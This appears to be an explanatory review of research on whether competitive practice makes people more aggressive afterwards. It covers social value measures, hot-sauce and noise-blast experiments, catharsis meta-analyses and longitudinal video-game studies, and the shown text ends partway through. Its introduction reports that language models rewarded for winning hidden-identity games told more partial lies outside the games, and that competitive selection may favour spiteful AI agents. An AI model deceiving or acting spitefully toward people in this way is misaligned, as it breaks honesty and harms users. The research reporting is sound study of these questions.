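# Does competitive practice make people more aggressive outside the competition? The human evidence and what it suggests for trained AI agents

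## What carry-over means and how it is measured

Competitive practice is repeated participation in contests where one side's success requires another's failure. Chess players, boxers, debaters and pupils whose school ranks them against their classmates for a scarce prize all do this for years. Many such contests are zero-sum, meaning that one player gains only what another loses. Psychologists and economists have studied whether this practice changes how people treat others once the contest is over. Carry-over is an effect of a contest on how people behave afterwards, in another situation or towards people who took no part.

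Whether competitors become "more aggressive afterwards" has no single answer because the phrase covers very different changes. A footballer may stay irritable for twenty minutes after the whistle, or loathe one opposing team for years while treating everyone else as before. She may become a little less willing to help anybody, without wishing anybody harm, or she may acquire a lasting readiness to hurt strangers. Evidence for one of these changes is poor evidence for another. A lasting drop in helpfulness and a lasting readiness to harm would both be changes of disposition, meaning a tendency that lasts over time and shows in many situations, but only the readiness to harm concerns aggression.

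The question also comes up for AI agents that learn by competing. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that developers who select agents on relative performance may end up favouring agents that value harming others for its own sake. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded language models for winning games of hidden identity. They then found that the models told fewer outright falsehoods but more partial lies in conversations outside the games.

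### Aggression and its neighbours

Aggression is behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid the harm. Anderson and Bushman (2002), in *Human Aggression*, add that the aggressor must believe both that the act will do harm and that the target wants to avoid it. A dentist who causes pain is therefore not aggressive, and neither is a player who breaks an opponent's ankle by accident. Anger makes aggression more likely, but it is not aggression because it is a feeling rather than an act. Violence is aggression meant to cause extreme harm, such as death, so a child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent.

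Contests complicate the question of intent. Anderson and Bushman separate the immediate goal of an act from its ultimate goal. For example, a robber means to harm the victim, but does so for the money. By that standard much of boxing is aggression, since each boxer means to hurt an opponent who is trying to avoid it, even if both ultimately want only the title. Carry-over concerns how boxers behave where the sport no longer calls for hurting anyone.

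Competitiveness is the wish to do better than others, and assertiveness is the habit of pressing one's claims firmly. Neither requires an intent to harm. Noba's *Aggression and Violence*, a chapter of an online psychology textbook, gives the example of a pushy salesperson, whom people may call aggressive but who doesn't want to hurt the customer. Years of sport might well make someone bargain harder over a salary or sulk after losing at cards. If a questionnaire counts this behavior as aggression, its results will show carry-over even where nobody has tried to harm anyone.

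Prosociality is willingness to help, trust and return favours. Kosse, Rajan and Tincani (2023), in *The Persistent Effect of Competition on Prosociality*, measure it by asking people to rate, on eleven-point scales, how willing they are to help others for nothing in return, how far they assume people have good intentions, and how ready they are to repay a favour. A fall in prosociality is not, by itself, a rise in aggression, because the lowest scores indicate indifference and distrust, and someone with those scores may never have hit anyone.

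### The weight on another person's payoff

Economists have a compact way to put generosity and spite on one line. Suppose a person judges an outcome by

U = own payoff + w × other's payoff

where w is the weight on others' payoff, that is, how much the person values another's gain relative to their own. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, uses a model of this form. A positive weight makes a person altruistic, a weight of zero makes them selfish in the ordinary sense, and a negative weight makes them spiteful: they count another's loss as a gain of their own.

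The person can now pay 1 so that a stranger gains 5, pay 1 so that a stranger loses 10, or keep their money.

| Weight w | Pay 1, stranger gains 5 | Pay 1, stranger loses 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1 + 1.5 = +0.5, accepts | −1 − 3 = −4, declines |
| 0.1 | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, declines | −1 − 1 = −2, declines |
| −0.2 | −1 − 1 = −2, declines | −1 + 2 = +1, accepts |

A person whose value falls from 0.3 to 0.1 no longer gives up 1 to hand a stranger 5, but would not hurt the stranger even if it cost nothing. A person whose value falls to −0.2 will pay to hurt the stranger. Many studies of competition offer only the chance to help, so they can't distinguish these two people, since both decline.

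The price of helping or harming others also affects which changes an experiment can detect. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 research teams each design an experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour. In one design, players could pay one unit to raise or lower other players' money by up to 30. At that price, someone who puts a weight of 0.1 on others' money still gives (−1 + 3 = +2), so the experiment would miss a fall from 0.3 to 0.1, but someone with a weight of −0.2 would pay to destroy others' money.

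Researchers usually estimate the weight from a series of such choices. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, use six. In one, the chooser gets 85 whatever happens and decides whether the other person gets 85, 15 or something in between. Another runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 85 for oneself and 15 for the other. Someone who wants the widest possible gap takes 85 and 15, giving up 15 to cost the other person 35. Such a person has a weight of −1, and Murphy and colleagues call this orientation competitive. They average the six choices and convert them into an angle:

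angle = arctan[(mean given to other − 50) / (mean kept for self − 50)]

They then sort the angles into types. In a small university sample, about 59% of people came out as prosocial, 35% as individualistic and 3% as competitive, averaged over the new measure and two older ones. The types are coarse. The individualistic band runs from roughly −12 to +22 degrees. Someone who followed the formula exactly would score about +8 degrees with a weight of either 0.3 or 0.1, and about −8 degrees with a weight of −0.2, so all three people in the table above would count as individualistic. A study could therefore find that competition left everyone's type unchanged even if it had shifted some people from mild kindness to mild spite.

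The weight also need not be the same for everyone the person meets. In Levine's full model it is

w = (a + λb) / (1 + λ)

where a is the person's own degree of altruism, b is the altruism they believe the other person to have, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that belief matters. Take a = 0.3 and λ = 0.5. Towards someone she thinks as kind as herself (b = 0.3), the person's weight is 0.3. Towards a rival she thinks spiteful (b = −0.3), it is 0.1. Her treatment of the rival has worsened although nothing about her own altruism has changed. Levine needed this term to fit results from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or, by refusing, leaves both with nothing. With λ at zero the model could not account for both the refusals and the modest demands that proposers made.

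### What a study must do to show a changed disposition

To show that competitive practice has changed a disposition, a study needs random assignment or a good control for selection, repeated practice, and an outcome measured after a delay, outside the contest, and with people who were not opponents.

Selection is the tendency of people who are already aggressive to choose certain games or sports, and it can look exactly like an effect of practice. Anderson and Bushman point out that people's settled ways of interpreting the social world also influence which situations they seek out or avoid. If hot-tempered boys join boxing clubs, boxers will get into more fights than swimmers even if boxing has no effect on aggression. Random assignment prevents this problem because chance, rather than temper, determines who does which activity.

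A study of carry-over must also look at repeated practice. Fifteen minutes of a game is a poor substitute for years of it, and researchers can't estimate the long-term effect by simply multiplying the short-term one. Kosse and colleagues note that repetition could strengthen the effect, if uncooperative behavior becomes a habit, or weaken it, if people get used to competing and stop reacting to it.

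Measuring carry-over requires an outcome outside the contest. In 26 of the 45 designs that Huber and colleagues ran, the moral choice itself affected the participant's chance of winning. In one of these, people reported how many puzzles they had solved and earned a bonus for reporting more than a randomly chosen rival. More lying under those rules may show only that lying now pays better. Someone who cares about others as much as before could lie more while the bonus is on offer and stop once it is gone.

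Someone who mistreats a former opponent outside the contest may hold a grudge, or may have a low opinion of that opponent of the kind Levine's b captures. To tell whether competition changed the person or just that relationship, a study must measure how they treat people who were never their opponents.

Waiting before measuring aggression helps separate a lasting change from a passing mood. Bodily arousal fades slowly, and Anderson and Bushman describe a theory that people misattribute what is left of it to the next thing that annoys them. Laboratory measures taken within minutes of a game therefore capture this leftover arousal as well as any more lasting effect. *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure* makes stability over time a condition for treating the weight people give to others as part of personality. When Murphy and colleagues gave people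 the measure's six choices twice, a week apart, the two sets of angles correlated at 0.915, so the measure is stable enough to detect a lasting change if one occurs.

Very little research meets all of these conditions. A trial that Kosse and colleagues ran in Chilean schools has a design that meets them, but it measured prosociality rather than aggression.

### When random assignment is impossible

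Researchers can't randomly assign children to ten years of boxing, so much of the evidence on long practice comes from observing people who chose it. The simplest method is a between-person comparison, which tests whether people who compete more are also more aggressive than people who compete less. This mixes any effect of practice with selection, meaning differences in who chooses to compete. A within-person comparison tests whether a person is more aggressive in years when they compete more than they usually do. This rules out constant traits and circumstances, such as temperament or upbringing, as explanations, but not things that change over time. For example, a divorce at home might lead a boy to join a gym and get into fights in the same year.

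Studies that follow people over time often rely on a regression of this form:

later aggression = a + b × practice + c × earlier aggression + error

The coefficient b is the difference in later aggression between people who started at the same measured level but differ by one unit of practice. If b is zero, practice doesn't help predict later aggression once earlier aggression is known. Accounting for earlier aggression is better than simply comparing boxers with swimmers, but the improvement depends on how well researchers measured it.

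Suppose practice has no effect on aggression but correlates at 0.3 with a stable aggressive trait, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects the trait and the rest is noise. The regression will still give a standardised b of about 0.08, because adjusting for a noisy score removes only part of the selection. A reader could easily mistake that for a small real effect. Better measurement reduces this problem, as do models that estimate each person's stable level and analyse only departures from it.

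### How big is a small effect?

Researchers usually express a difference between two groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.1 SD means that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The figure is 56% at 0.2 SD, which is conventionally considered small, and 64% at 0.5 SD. Huber and colleagues pooled 18,123 participants and estimated that competition reduced moral behaviour by about 0.09 SD. With a difference that small, someone comparing one participant from each condition could tell which had competed only slightly more often than by chance.

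Long-term studies tend to report correlations instead. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance it accounts for, so a correlation of 0.1 accounts for 1% of the variance between people. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 0.2 SD, so the two measures can't be compared without converting one to the other.

A single experiment is an unreliable way to measure effects this small. Huber and colleagues calculated that a team using one of their designs, chosen at random, with about 400 participants could expect a result anywhere from −0.48 to +0.31 SD. Two honestly conducted studies could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether competition corrupts people or improves them.

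A small average effect can still matter for rare and serious acts. Suppose that only the most aggressive 1% of people ever commit some kind of assault, and that practice raises everyone's aggression by 0.1 SD. The share above the old threshold then rises to about 1.3%, which means nearly a third more assaults, even though nobody would notice the shift in an ordinary acquaintance. This calculation assumes that practice affects everyone equally. If it mostly makes mild people slightly less generous, the average could shift by the same amount with no additional assaults.

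## Aggression in the minutes after a competitive game

The quickest way for a contest to make someone aggressive is through frustration and physical arousal that last a few minutes after it ends. For example, a tennis player has just lost to someone who returned everything she hit. Her heart is still pounding when a driver who had nothing to do with the match cuts in front of her at the car park exit, and she shouts an insult she would have kept to herself an hour earlier.

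### From a blocked goal to the next person

In 1939 the psychologist John Dollard and his colleagues at Yale proposed the frustration-aggression hypothesis. They defined frustration as interference with someone's progress towards a goal, and claimed that it always leads to some form of aggression and that aggression never occurs without it. Contests are full of such interference because opponents try to stop each other from winning. But the hypothesis is too strong if taken literally, since many people lose at tennis and go home in a good mood.

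Leonard Berkowitz revised the frustration-aggression hypothesis in 1989. He argued that a blocked goal makes people ready to aggress only to the extent that it feels unpleasant, and that other unpleasant experiences, such as pain, can have the same effect. An expected defeat should therefore provoke less aggression than one caused by a bad call. The surroundings also affect whether people act on this readiness. Berkowitz and LePage (1967) described experiments in which people who had watched violence attacked someone who had angered them. The attacks were especially strong if they associated that person with the victim of the violence.

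Arousal from a game can carry aggression over to the next encounter. *A meta-analytic review of anger management activities that increase or decrease arousal* (Kjærvik and Bushman, 2024) starts from Schachter and Singer's 1962 theory that an emotion consists of bodily arousal plus a label, which people take from whatever seems to explain the arousal. On this theory, a tennis player whose heart is still racing after a match can become angry at a driver because the driver is the nearest explanation for the arousal. If this is right, the aggression should fade as the heart slows, and exercise without an opponent should produce it too.

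By 1969 psychologists were testing how competition affects children's aggression, and Nelson and colleagues studied its effect in combination with an aggressive model. In a closely related experiment, 135 boys in first and second grade watched an aggressive model, a boisterous but harmless one, or nobody. A third of the boys then won competitive games, a third lost them, and a third played without competing. Observers afterwards recorded how each boy behaved in free play. Neither competition nor a model had a significant effect on aggression alone. Together, they made boys who had seen the aggressive model more aggressive and boys who had seen the boisterous one more boisterous. The effect was as strong in winners as in losers, which frustration does not easily explain. It seems more likely that competition energised the boys and the model influenced how they used that energy.

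### Four games and a cup of hot sauce

Most experiments on video games and aggression compare violent games with peaceful ones. Adachi and Willoughby (2011), in *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior*, pointed out that violent games also tend to be more competitive, so competition might explain part of the difference in aggression. They tried to separate the effects of violence and competition by choosing commercial games that players rated as similar in other respects.

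For their first experiment, Adachi and Willoughby needed two games that differed only in violence. Fourteen students tried *Conan*, a game of sword and axe fights, and *Fuel*, a racing game, and rated both on seven-point scales. *Conan* scored 5.4 for violence and *Fuel* 1.5. The games had similar ratings for competitiveness (5.1 for *Conan* and 5.5 for *Fuel*), difficulty and pace. The researchers then randomly assigned 42 other students to play one of the two games for twelve minutes.

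Two or three minutes later, the students prepared hot sauce for a stranger in what they believed was an unrelated study of food preferences. A questionnaire showed that this person disliked spicy food, and the students knew that he or she would have to drink everything in the cup. They chose one of four sauces, from mild to very hot, and decided how much to pour. The stranger didn't exist. Adachi and Willoughby measured aggression by adding the standard scores for the sauce's hotness and weight.

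Players of the violent game scored 0.09 and players of the racing game scored −0.09, a difference well within what chance could produce. With 21 people per game, the margin of error is about 0.6 SD in either direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of violence.

The second experiment also varied competitiveness. Sixty students each played one of four games, with fifteen students per game. The games were a one-on-one fighting game, a zombie shooter, a puzzle game about steering a marble through mazes, and *Fuel*. The students rated all four about equally difficult and fast.

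| Game | Competitiveness (1–7) | Violence (1–7) | Change in heart rate (beats per minute) | Hot-sauce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mortal Kombat versus DC Universe* (fighting) | 6.1 | 5.2 | +11.5 | 0.90 |
| *Fuel* (racing) | 5.4 | 1.3 | +2.0 | 0.79 |
| *Left 4 Dead 2* (zombies) | 3.1 | 5.9 | −1.5 | −0.78 |
| *Marble Blast Ultra* (mazes) | 1.4 | 1.1 | +0.8 | −0.91 |

People who had played either of the two most competitive games served more or hotter sauce than those who had played the other two, and the violence of the game made no detectable difference. The gap between the two pairs of games was more than one SD, compared with a pooled effect of competition on moral behaviour of 0.09 SD in the experiments by Huber and colleagues.

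The study had sixty students but only four games, and the games differed in many ways that nobody rated. For example, *Fuel* has rival drivers, while *Marble Blast Ultra* has no other characters. One game may also have been more annoying or boring than another. If each game had its own effect on aggression and competitiveness had none, the two most competitive games would still produce the most aggression one time in six by chance. The study also had no group that did the hot sauce test without playing a game first, so the less competitive games may have calmed people down rather than the competitive ones making them more aggressive.

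The heart rates also fit the proposed explanation less well than they first seem to. Adachi and Willoughby suggested arousal as one route to aggression, noting that only the two competitive games raised heart rate significantly. But the fighting game raised it more than five times as much as the racing game did, and the hot-sauce scores for the two games were almost the same. If arousal causes the aggression, a small increase is apparently enough.

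### Attempts to repeat the result

*Short-Term Effects of Competitive Video Games on Aggression* (Sun, Hao and Liu, 2023) compared two versions of one racing game, which avoids the problem of comparing different games. Students in Chongqing played either alone, for points, or against five computer-controlled drivers. The two groups rated their versions differently only on competition. Those who had raced against opponents then chose more chilli powder for a stranger who disliked it, averaging 2.95 on a five-point scale against 1.88 for solo players, a difference of 1.11 SD.

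The result deserves less confidence than its size suggests. Only 35 students supplied usable data, so the plausible range for the effect is 0.39 to 1.82 SD. The experimenters knew which version each student had played. Solo players also received a fixed 50 yuan, while competitors were paid by rank, with only 5 yuan for first place, according to the paper. The lower pay might itself have led competitors to serve hotter food. The paper also shows signs of careless reporting, since the numbers of men and women in each group don't add up to the group totals.

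Between the race and the chilli powder, the students spent about a quarter of an hour picking aggressive words out of a stream of neutral ones. Competitors did this faster, at 517 milliseconds per aggressive word against 575, and their brains showed a larger electrical response to the words. Sun and colleagues estimate that this response accounts for about a third of the effect on chilli powder, and conclude that competition brings aggressive thoughts to mind. But the word task might itself have been a cue of the sort Berkowitz described. If so, the experiment resembles the one with the schoolboys, in which competition increased aggression only when combined with an aggressive example.

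A much larger experiment by Hawk and Ridge (2021), *Is It Only the Violence?*, varied all the likely causes at once. The 408 participants played a violent or nonviolent game, on an easy or difficult setting, and either competed and won, competed and lost, or didn't compete against another player. *Is It Only the Violence?* reports that competition raised aggression, while violence, difficulty and winning or losing had no significant effect. This is the best evidence that competition has some effect of its own. With that many people, though, a difference of about 0.2 SD is enough to reach statistical significance, so the result isn't evidence for an effect as large as one SD.

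If blocked goals were the main cause of the aggression, losers should have been more aggressive than winners, who got what they wanted. Perhaps winners also find their opponents' interference unpleasant until they win. The contest may also put both sides in a combative frame of mind that has little to do with frustration.

Other experiments do point to frustration. The University of Rochester's *Aggressive Behavior Linked to Players' Experiences* summarises research by Andrew Przybylski and Richard Ryan, who found that people became more aggressive when they failed to master a game or its controls, whether or not the game was violent. Neuroscience News' *Feelings of Failure, Not Violent Content, Foster Aggression in Gamers* reports that they ran six laboratory experiments with nearly 600 participants, altering the controls and difficulty of games they had built for the purpose. Berkowitz's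 emphasis on unpleasantness can reconcile these results with those of Hawk and Ridge, who found no effect of difficulty. A hard game can be absorbing, whereas controls that make a player feel incompetent are unpleasant.

The evidence on violence is also mixed. In *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression*, players of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* poured a stranger an average of 16 grams of chilli sauce, against 9 grams for players of the gentle *LittleBigPlanet 2*. Adachi and Willoughby's objection applies here, because the two games differ in far more than violence. Experiments in this field that find an effect often lack good controls, and those that find none often lack precision. *Game violence, game difficulty, and 2D:4D digit ratio* addressed these weaknesses. Its published version (*Psychological Science*, 2019) reported no effect of either violence or difficulty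 on aggressive behaviour, but it leaves open the effect of competition.

### What noise blasts and hot sauce measure

Researchers can't let participants hit each other, so they measure aggression indirectly. The most common measure in research on violent games is the competitive reaction time task. Participants believe they are racing another person to press a button, and the winner of each round chooses the volume and length of a noise blast that the loser will hear. Louder and longer blasts count as more aggressive.

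This task is a flawed measure of carry-over from competition because it is itself a competition. Adachi and Willoughby note that a player might choose a loud blast to slow the opponent down in the next round. Someone who has just played a competitive game may still be trying to win, and would then score as aggressive without wanting to harm anyone for its own sake. They also cite a study by Ferguson and Rueda in which scores on the task were unrelated to questionnaire measures of aggressiveness, domestic violence or violent crime.

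The task also leaves researchers a lot of freedom in scoring. They can average the volume, average the duration, multiply the two, or use only the first round, before the opponent has had a chance to retaliate. Suppose that competition has no effect and a researcher tries five independent scores, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that at least one comes out significant is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

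or nearly one in four. Real scores from the same task overlap, which lowers this figure, but it will still exceed the 5% that readers expect. The solution is to fix the scoring rule before seeing the data.

Hot sauce suits questions about carry-over better, because the stranger was never an opponent and serving a hotter sauce wins nothing. But its scoring has problems too. Adachi and Willoughby added hotness to weight, so a lot of mild sauce can score the same as a little of the hottest. *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression* used grams alone, and Sun and colleagues used a five-point scale. A few people who pour a lot can skew results measured in grams. Among the *Call of Duty* players, the standard deviation was 15 grams, almost as large as the average.

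It is also unclear how much someone's choice of hot sauce reveals about them. Scores correlate with questionnaire measures of aggressiveness at around 0.3, so the two share about 9% of their variance. When Adachi and Willoughby wrote, nobody had tested whether the scores predict aggression outside the laboratory. Some people may treat the task as a practical joke invited by the experimenter. Others see through it, and Adachi and Willoughby dropped 11 of the original 113 participants for that reason. The task is probably a fair test of whether people will cause a stranger minor discomfort when an authority has set up the opportunity, which is very different from assault.

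### Do contests let off steam?

An older idea, the catharsis hypothesis, predicts that a hard contest will leave people less aggressive. Mueller (1976) describes the "hydraulic" model behind it, in which an aggressive drive, once aroused, has to find some release. If the model were correct, boxers would be less aggressive toward people they met after a match.

Kjærvik and Bushman's review is the broadest test of the idea. It combined 154 studies with 10,189 participants and compared activities that lower arousal, such as meditation and relaxation, with activities that raise it, such as running or hitting a punchbag. Calming activities reduced anger and aggression by 0.63 SD on average. Activities that raised arousal made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.02 SD (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09). Excluding anger and hostility, the average change in aggression was −0.11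 SD, and the interval also included zero.

Aggressive activities such as kickboxing and paintball had an average effect of −0.03 SD, about the same as the −0.05 SD for non-aggressive ones. This counts against the catharsis theory, because if people needed to discharge aggression, hitting things should work better than harmless exercise. The effect was −0.13 SD for punching or kicking an object and almost exactly zero for martial arts, and neither was statistically significant.

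Ball sports reduced anger by 0.36 SD, averaged over only seven results, and defenders of catharsis could cite this as support. *Effects of different types of physical exercise interventions on aggressive behavior* (2026) pooled twelve studies of young people, with 1,709 participants, and found that exercise programmes reduced anger by 0.64 SD, although results varied widely between studies. *Effects of sports intervention on aggression in children and adolescents* found a reduction of 0.29 SD in hostility and no significant change in anger. But children who join such programmes also get a coach, company and something enjoyable to do. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest that play improves people's mood, which would explain why ball games reduced anger while jogging raised it by 0.71 SD.

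These results also count against the arousal theory. A football match raises the heart rate far more than a racing game on a screen, so if leftover arousal readily turned into anger, ball sports should have made people angrier. The theory fits the evidence better among students and in laboratories. Arousing activities increased anger and aggression by 0.33 SD among students and reduced them by 0.18 SD among everyone else. Their average effect was +0.26 SD in laboratories, just short of significance, and −0.17 SD outside them. Adachi and Willoughby tested students in laboratories, as did Sun and colleagues, so their results might have been weaker, or even reversed, among adults playing five-a-side football after work.

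### From minutes to a disposition

If competing raises aggression by as much as one SD in the short run, and the effect halves every five minutes, only about 1/4,000 of an SD remains after an hour. Someone who competed every evening for ten years would then have several thousand short spells of irritability, but would be no more aggressive than anyone else the next morning. Short-run effects can't add up to a lasting disposition if each one disappears before the next begins.

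Competitive practice can have a lasting effect only if each contest changes something that persists after the player's heart rate returns to normal. Anderson and Bushman's general aggression model, which several of these experiments drew on, proposes that people who repeatedly rehearse hostile thoughts come to have them more readily and eventually see hostility where none exists. Single-session experiments can show that competition sometimes triggers hostile thoughts, but not that those thoughts become habitual.

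Adachi and Willoughby's data hint that one session of competitive play doesn't make people more aggressive in general. After playing, the students completed a questionnaire about their general aggressiveness, which the researchers used to check that random assignment had produced similar groups. Players of the two most competitive games had, on average, served more or hotter sauce than players of the other two, but they described themselves as no more aggressive. This is what one would expect if the game had changed their mood but not their character. It is weak evidence, because only fifteen people played each game and the questions were about how they usually behave.

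Studies of young children come closer to repeated practice. Bay-Hinitz, Peterson and Quilitch (1994), in *Cooperative games*, observed 70 four- and five-year-olds in preschool classes that switched between competitive and cooperative games. Aggression rose after competitive games and fell during cooperative ones, and it changed similarly in later free play, so the effect extended beyond the games. These shifts in both directions suggest that the children were responding to recent experience rather than acquiring a fixed trait. Keleş (2026), in *Competition in Early Childhood*, reviewed 56 studies of children up to the age of eight and found competition neither uniformly harmful nor uniformly beneficial. In one study, losing could lead to aggression, particularly among children whom their peers liked less, but it also prompted some children to find ways to cope and rejoin the game.

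If competition gradually made people more aggressive, their aggression would rise from month to month before sessions as well as after them, and it would stay high during a break from playing.

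## Years of violent and competitive video games

Most of the evidence on whether repeated practice turns brief irritation into a lasting disposition comes from video games. Millions of teenagers play them for hours each week, and researchers can survey the same teenagers year after year. Nearly all of these studies were designed to measure the effect of violent content, and only a few separate it from the effect of competition. They are still relevant to competitive practice because violent games are often competitive, and a lasting effect of either violence or competition would have to build up in much the same way.

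### How a habit of aggression might form

Anderson and Bushman's general aggression model is the main theory of that build-up. *Does violence in video games impact aggression and empathy?* (Lacko, Machackova and Smahel, 2024) describes how the model explains a single episode. A person's temperament and attitudes, together with features of the situation such as an insult or a violent game, affect their mood, thoughts and bodily arousal. The person then judges the situation, either impulsively or after reflection, and acts. Other people's reactions influence the next episode.

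The long-term part of the model covers the effects of repeated play. In a shooting game, a player learns that someone coming round a corner is probably an enemy and that it is best to fire first. Psychologists call such a mental outline of what happens and how to respond a script. The player rehearses the script in each session, which makes it easier to recall. Eventually he may use it outside the game. If a boy bumps into him in a school corridor, for example, he may take it as an attack and shove back. The model also includes desensitisation, in which repeated exposure to violence dulls the distress people normally feel at it.

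If the model is right, people who play more should become more aggressive than otherwise similar people who play less. The change should persist for weeks after they last played, because it is stored in memory rather than caused by temporary arousal, and it should grow with years of play. It should also affect how they treat classmates, siblings and strangers, since a habit of seeing hostility isn't tied to one opponent. But the model doesn't specify how many hours of play this takes, how fast the effect grows or whether it levels off. Its defenders can therefore answer almost any null result by suggesting that researchers measured aggression too early or too late.

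A nonviolent contest could also give people practice in assuming that others are hostile. A poker player correctly assumes that everyone at the table wants to deceive her and take her money. On this model, years of poker could make her aggressive if she came to assume the same of her colleagues.

### One small number, two conclusions

*Metaanalysis of the relationship between violent video game play and physical aggression* (Prescott, Sargent and Hull, 2018) pooled 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people for between three months and four years. It counted only physical aggression, as reported by the children themselves or by parents, teachers and peers. Dartmouth's announcement of the results, *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018), gives hitting someone and being sent to the school principal for fighting as examples.

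Each study's regression predicted later aggression from violent game play, adjusting for earlier aggression. The average standardised coefficient was 0.11, meaning that one standard deviation (SD) more violent game play went with 0.11 SD more aggression later. The coefficient fell to 0.08 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.10) when the regressions included every other available covariate.

Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020), in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people, many of them from the same studies as the first analysis. The average effect was 0.059 (confidence interval 0.034 to 0.084). The two analyses have overlapping confidence intervals but opposite conclusions. Jay Hull, the senior author of the first, said it was clear that violent play is associated with later increases in physical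 aggression. Drummond and colleagues concluded that the studies do not support any substantial long-term link.

Researchers disagree partly about how small an effect can be and still matter. Drummond and colleagues decided before they began that 0.10 was the smallest correlation they would treat as meaningful, because they thought flaws in method could easily produce anything smaller. Prescott's 0.08 is also below that threshold. The threshold is a convention, and reviewers of the Drummond paper disagreed about it. One proposed about 0.04, which both averages exceed, and another proposed about 0.2.

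Scientific American's *Do Violent Video Games Trigger Aggression?* reports the same argument with figures for children. Christopher Ferguson, one of Drummond's co-authors, points out that an effect of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Hull replies with an earlier study of his own that found an effect of about that size. Among children who had not been sent to the principal for fighting in the previous month, 4.8% of those who rarely played violent games were sent at least once over the next eight months, compared with 9% of those who played them often. The comparison leaves out children who played a moderate amount, and one month without being sent to the principal for fighting is weak evidence that the two groups started out alike.

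Hull is right that an effect can explain little of the variance and still be harmful. A correlation of 0.08 corresponds to a gap of about 0.16 SD between the half of children who play more and the half who play less. If 1% of those who play less committed a serious assault, about 1.5% of those who play more would. Those extra assaults would matter to any school if the games caused them.

Violent games may not have made players more aggressive, because selection and a noisy questionnaire can produce a coefficient of this size without any effect of play. Lacko and colleagues estimate that teenagers' stable level of violent play correlates at 0.24 with their stable level of physical aggression. If selection explained all of that correlation and the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.7, a regression that adjusted for earlier aggression would still give play a coefficient of about 0.06, which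 is the average Drummond found.

### Better studies, smaller effects

Drummond and colleagues also scored each study from 0 to 6 for good practice. The ten studies that scored 3 or more had an average effect of 0.012, with a confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.034. Three practices made a clear difference:

| Practice | Average effect in studies that followed it | Average effect in the others |
|---|---|---|
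| Standardised measure of aggression | 0.026 (17 studies) | 0.113 (11 studies) |
| Clinically validated measure of aggression | −0.005 (5 studies) | 0.070 (23 studies) |
| Independent ratings of how violent the games were | 0.028 (12 studies) | 0.079 (16 studies) |

This pattern is suspicious because poor measurement normally hides real effects. A likely explanation is that researchers without a fixed measure can choose, perhaps without noticing, the version that gives the clearest result. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* (Przybylski and Weinstein, 2019) describes an example from a large project in Singapore. Successive papers used the same children's answers but calculated the score for violent play from different questions. One paper subtracted points for answers about games in which players help each other, and another counted those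 answers separately.

The table can also be read another way, because clinical questionnaires pick out children with serious conduct problems and may miss a modest rise in shoving among other children. The good practices also tend to occur together in the work of particular teams. Dartmouth researchers reported that the effect was largest among white participants and absent among Hispanic participants, which they suggested might reflect cultural differences in sympathy for victims. Drummond and colleagues reply that most of the Hispanic participants came from one city, Laredo in Texas, and that the studies there used well-validated measures. Ferguson himself ran several of those studies. There were only three Hispanic samples, with 750 people in total, so nobody can tell whether the culture, the questionnaire or the research team made the difference.

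The evidence on whether the effects of violent games accumulate counts against the general aggression model, but not decisively. Drummond and colleagues found slightly smaller effects in studies with longer follow-ups, where the model predicts larger ones. However, participants may not have kept playing throughout the follow-up. A boy who played shooters heavily at 12 may have given them up by 16, and a study that measured his play only once would still count him as a heavy player.

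Self-report adds errors in both directions. Some teenagers exaggerate for fun, and those who claim both to play all night and to fight every day inflate the correlation between gaming and aggression. Other players may hide their aggression because they know what researchers suspect. Seetahul and Greitemeyer (2024), in *The Game Within the Game*, told some participants that researchers wanted to confirm that violent games increase aggression, and told others that researchers expected no effect. Violent play was associated with aggression only in the second group. Habitual players in the first group had evidently adjusted their answers to appear less aggressive.

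### Assigned play, carers' ratings and server logs

A few studies were designed to avoid one or another of these problems. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, removed selection by deciding at random who would play. They recruited 90 adults in Germany, aged 18 to 45, who had played few or no video games in the previous six months. One group received *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which violence helps players advance, another received *The Sims 3*, in which players run the daily lives of a virtual household, and a third received no game. The two gaming groups were told to play for at least half an hour a day for eight weeks, and they averaged 35 and 32 hours respectively. Everyone took a long battery of tests before the eight weeks began, at least a day after the last session, and two months after that.

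Kühn and colleagues compared the *Grand Theft Auto* players with each of the other groups on the battery's 52 outcomes at each later date, which made 208 tests. About ten of these should be significant by chance alone. Eight were significant, only three of them in the direction of harm, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

One of the eight fits the general aggression model only if the group that played no game is left out. On a word-completion test, which measures how readily aggressive words come to mind, the *Grand Theft Auto* players' average score rose from 0.11 to 0.19 over the eight weeks, while the *Sims* players' rose only from 0.15 to 0.17. But the average for people who played no game also rose, from 0.12 to 0.19, so playing *Grand Theft Auto* doesn't explain the increase.

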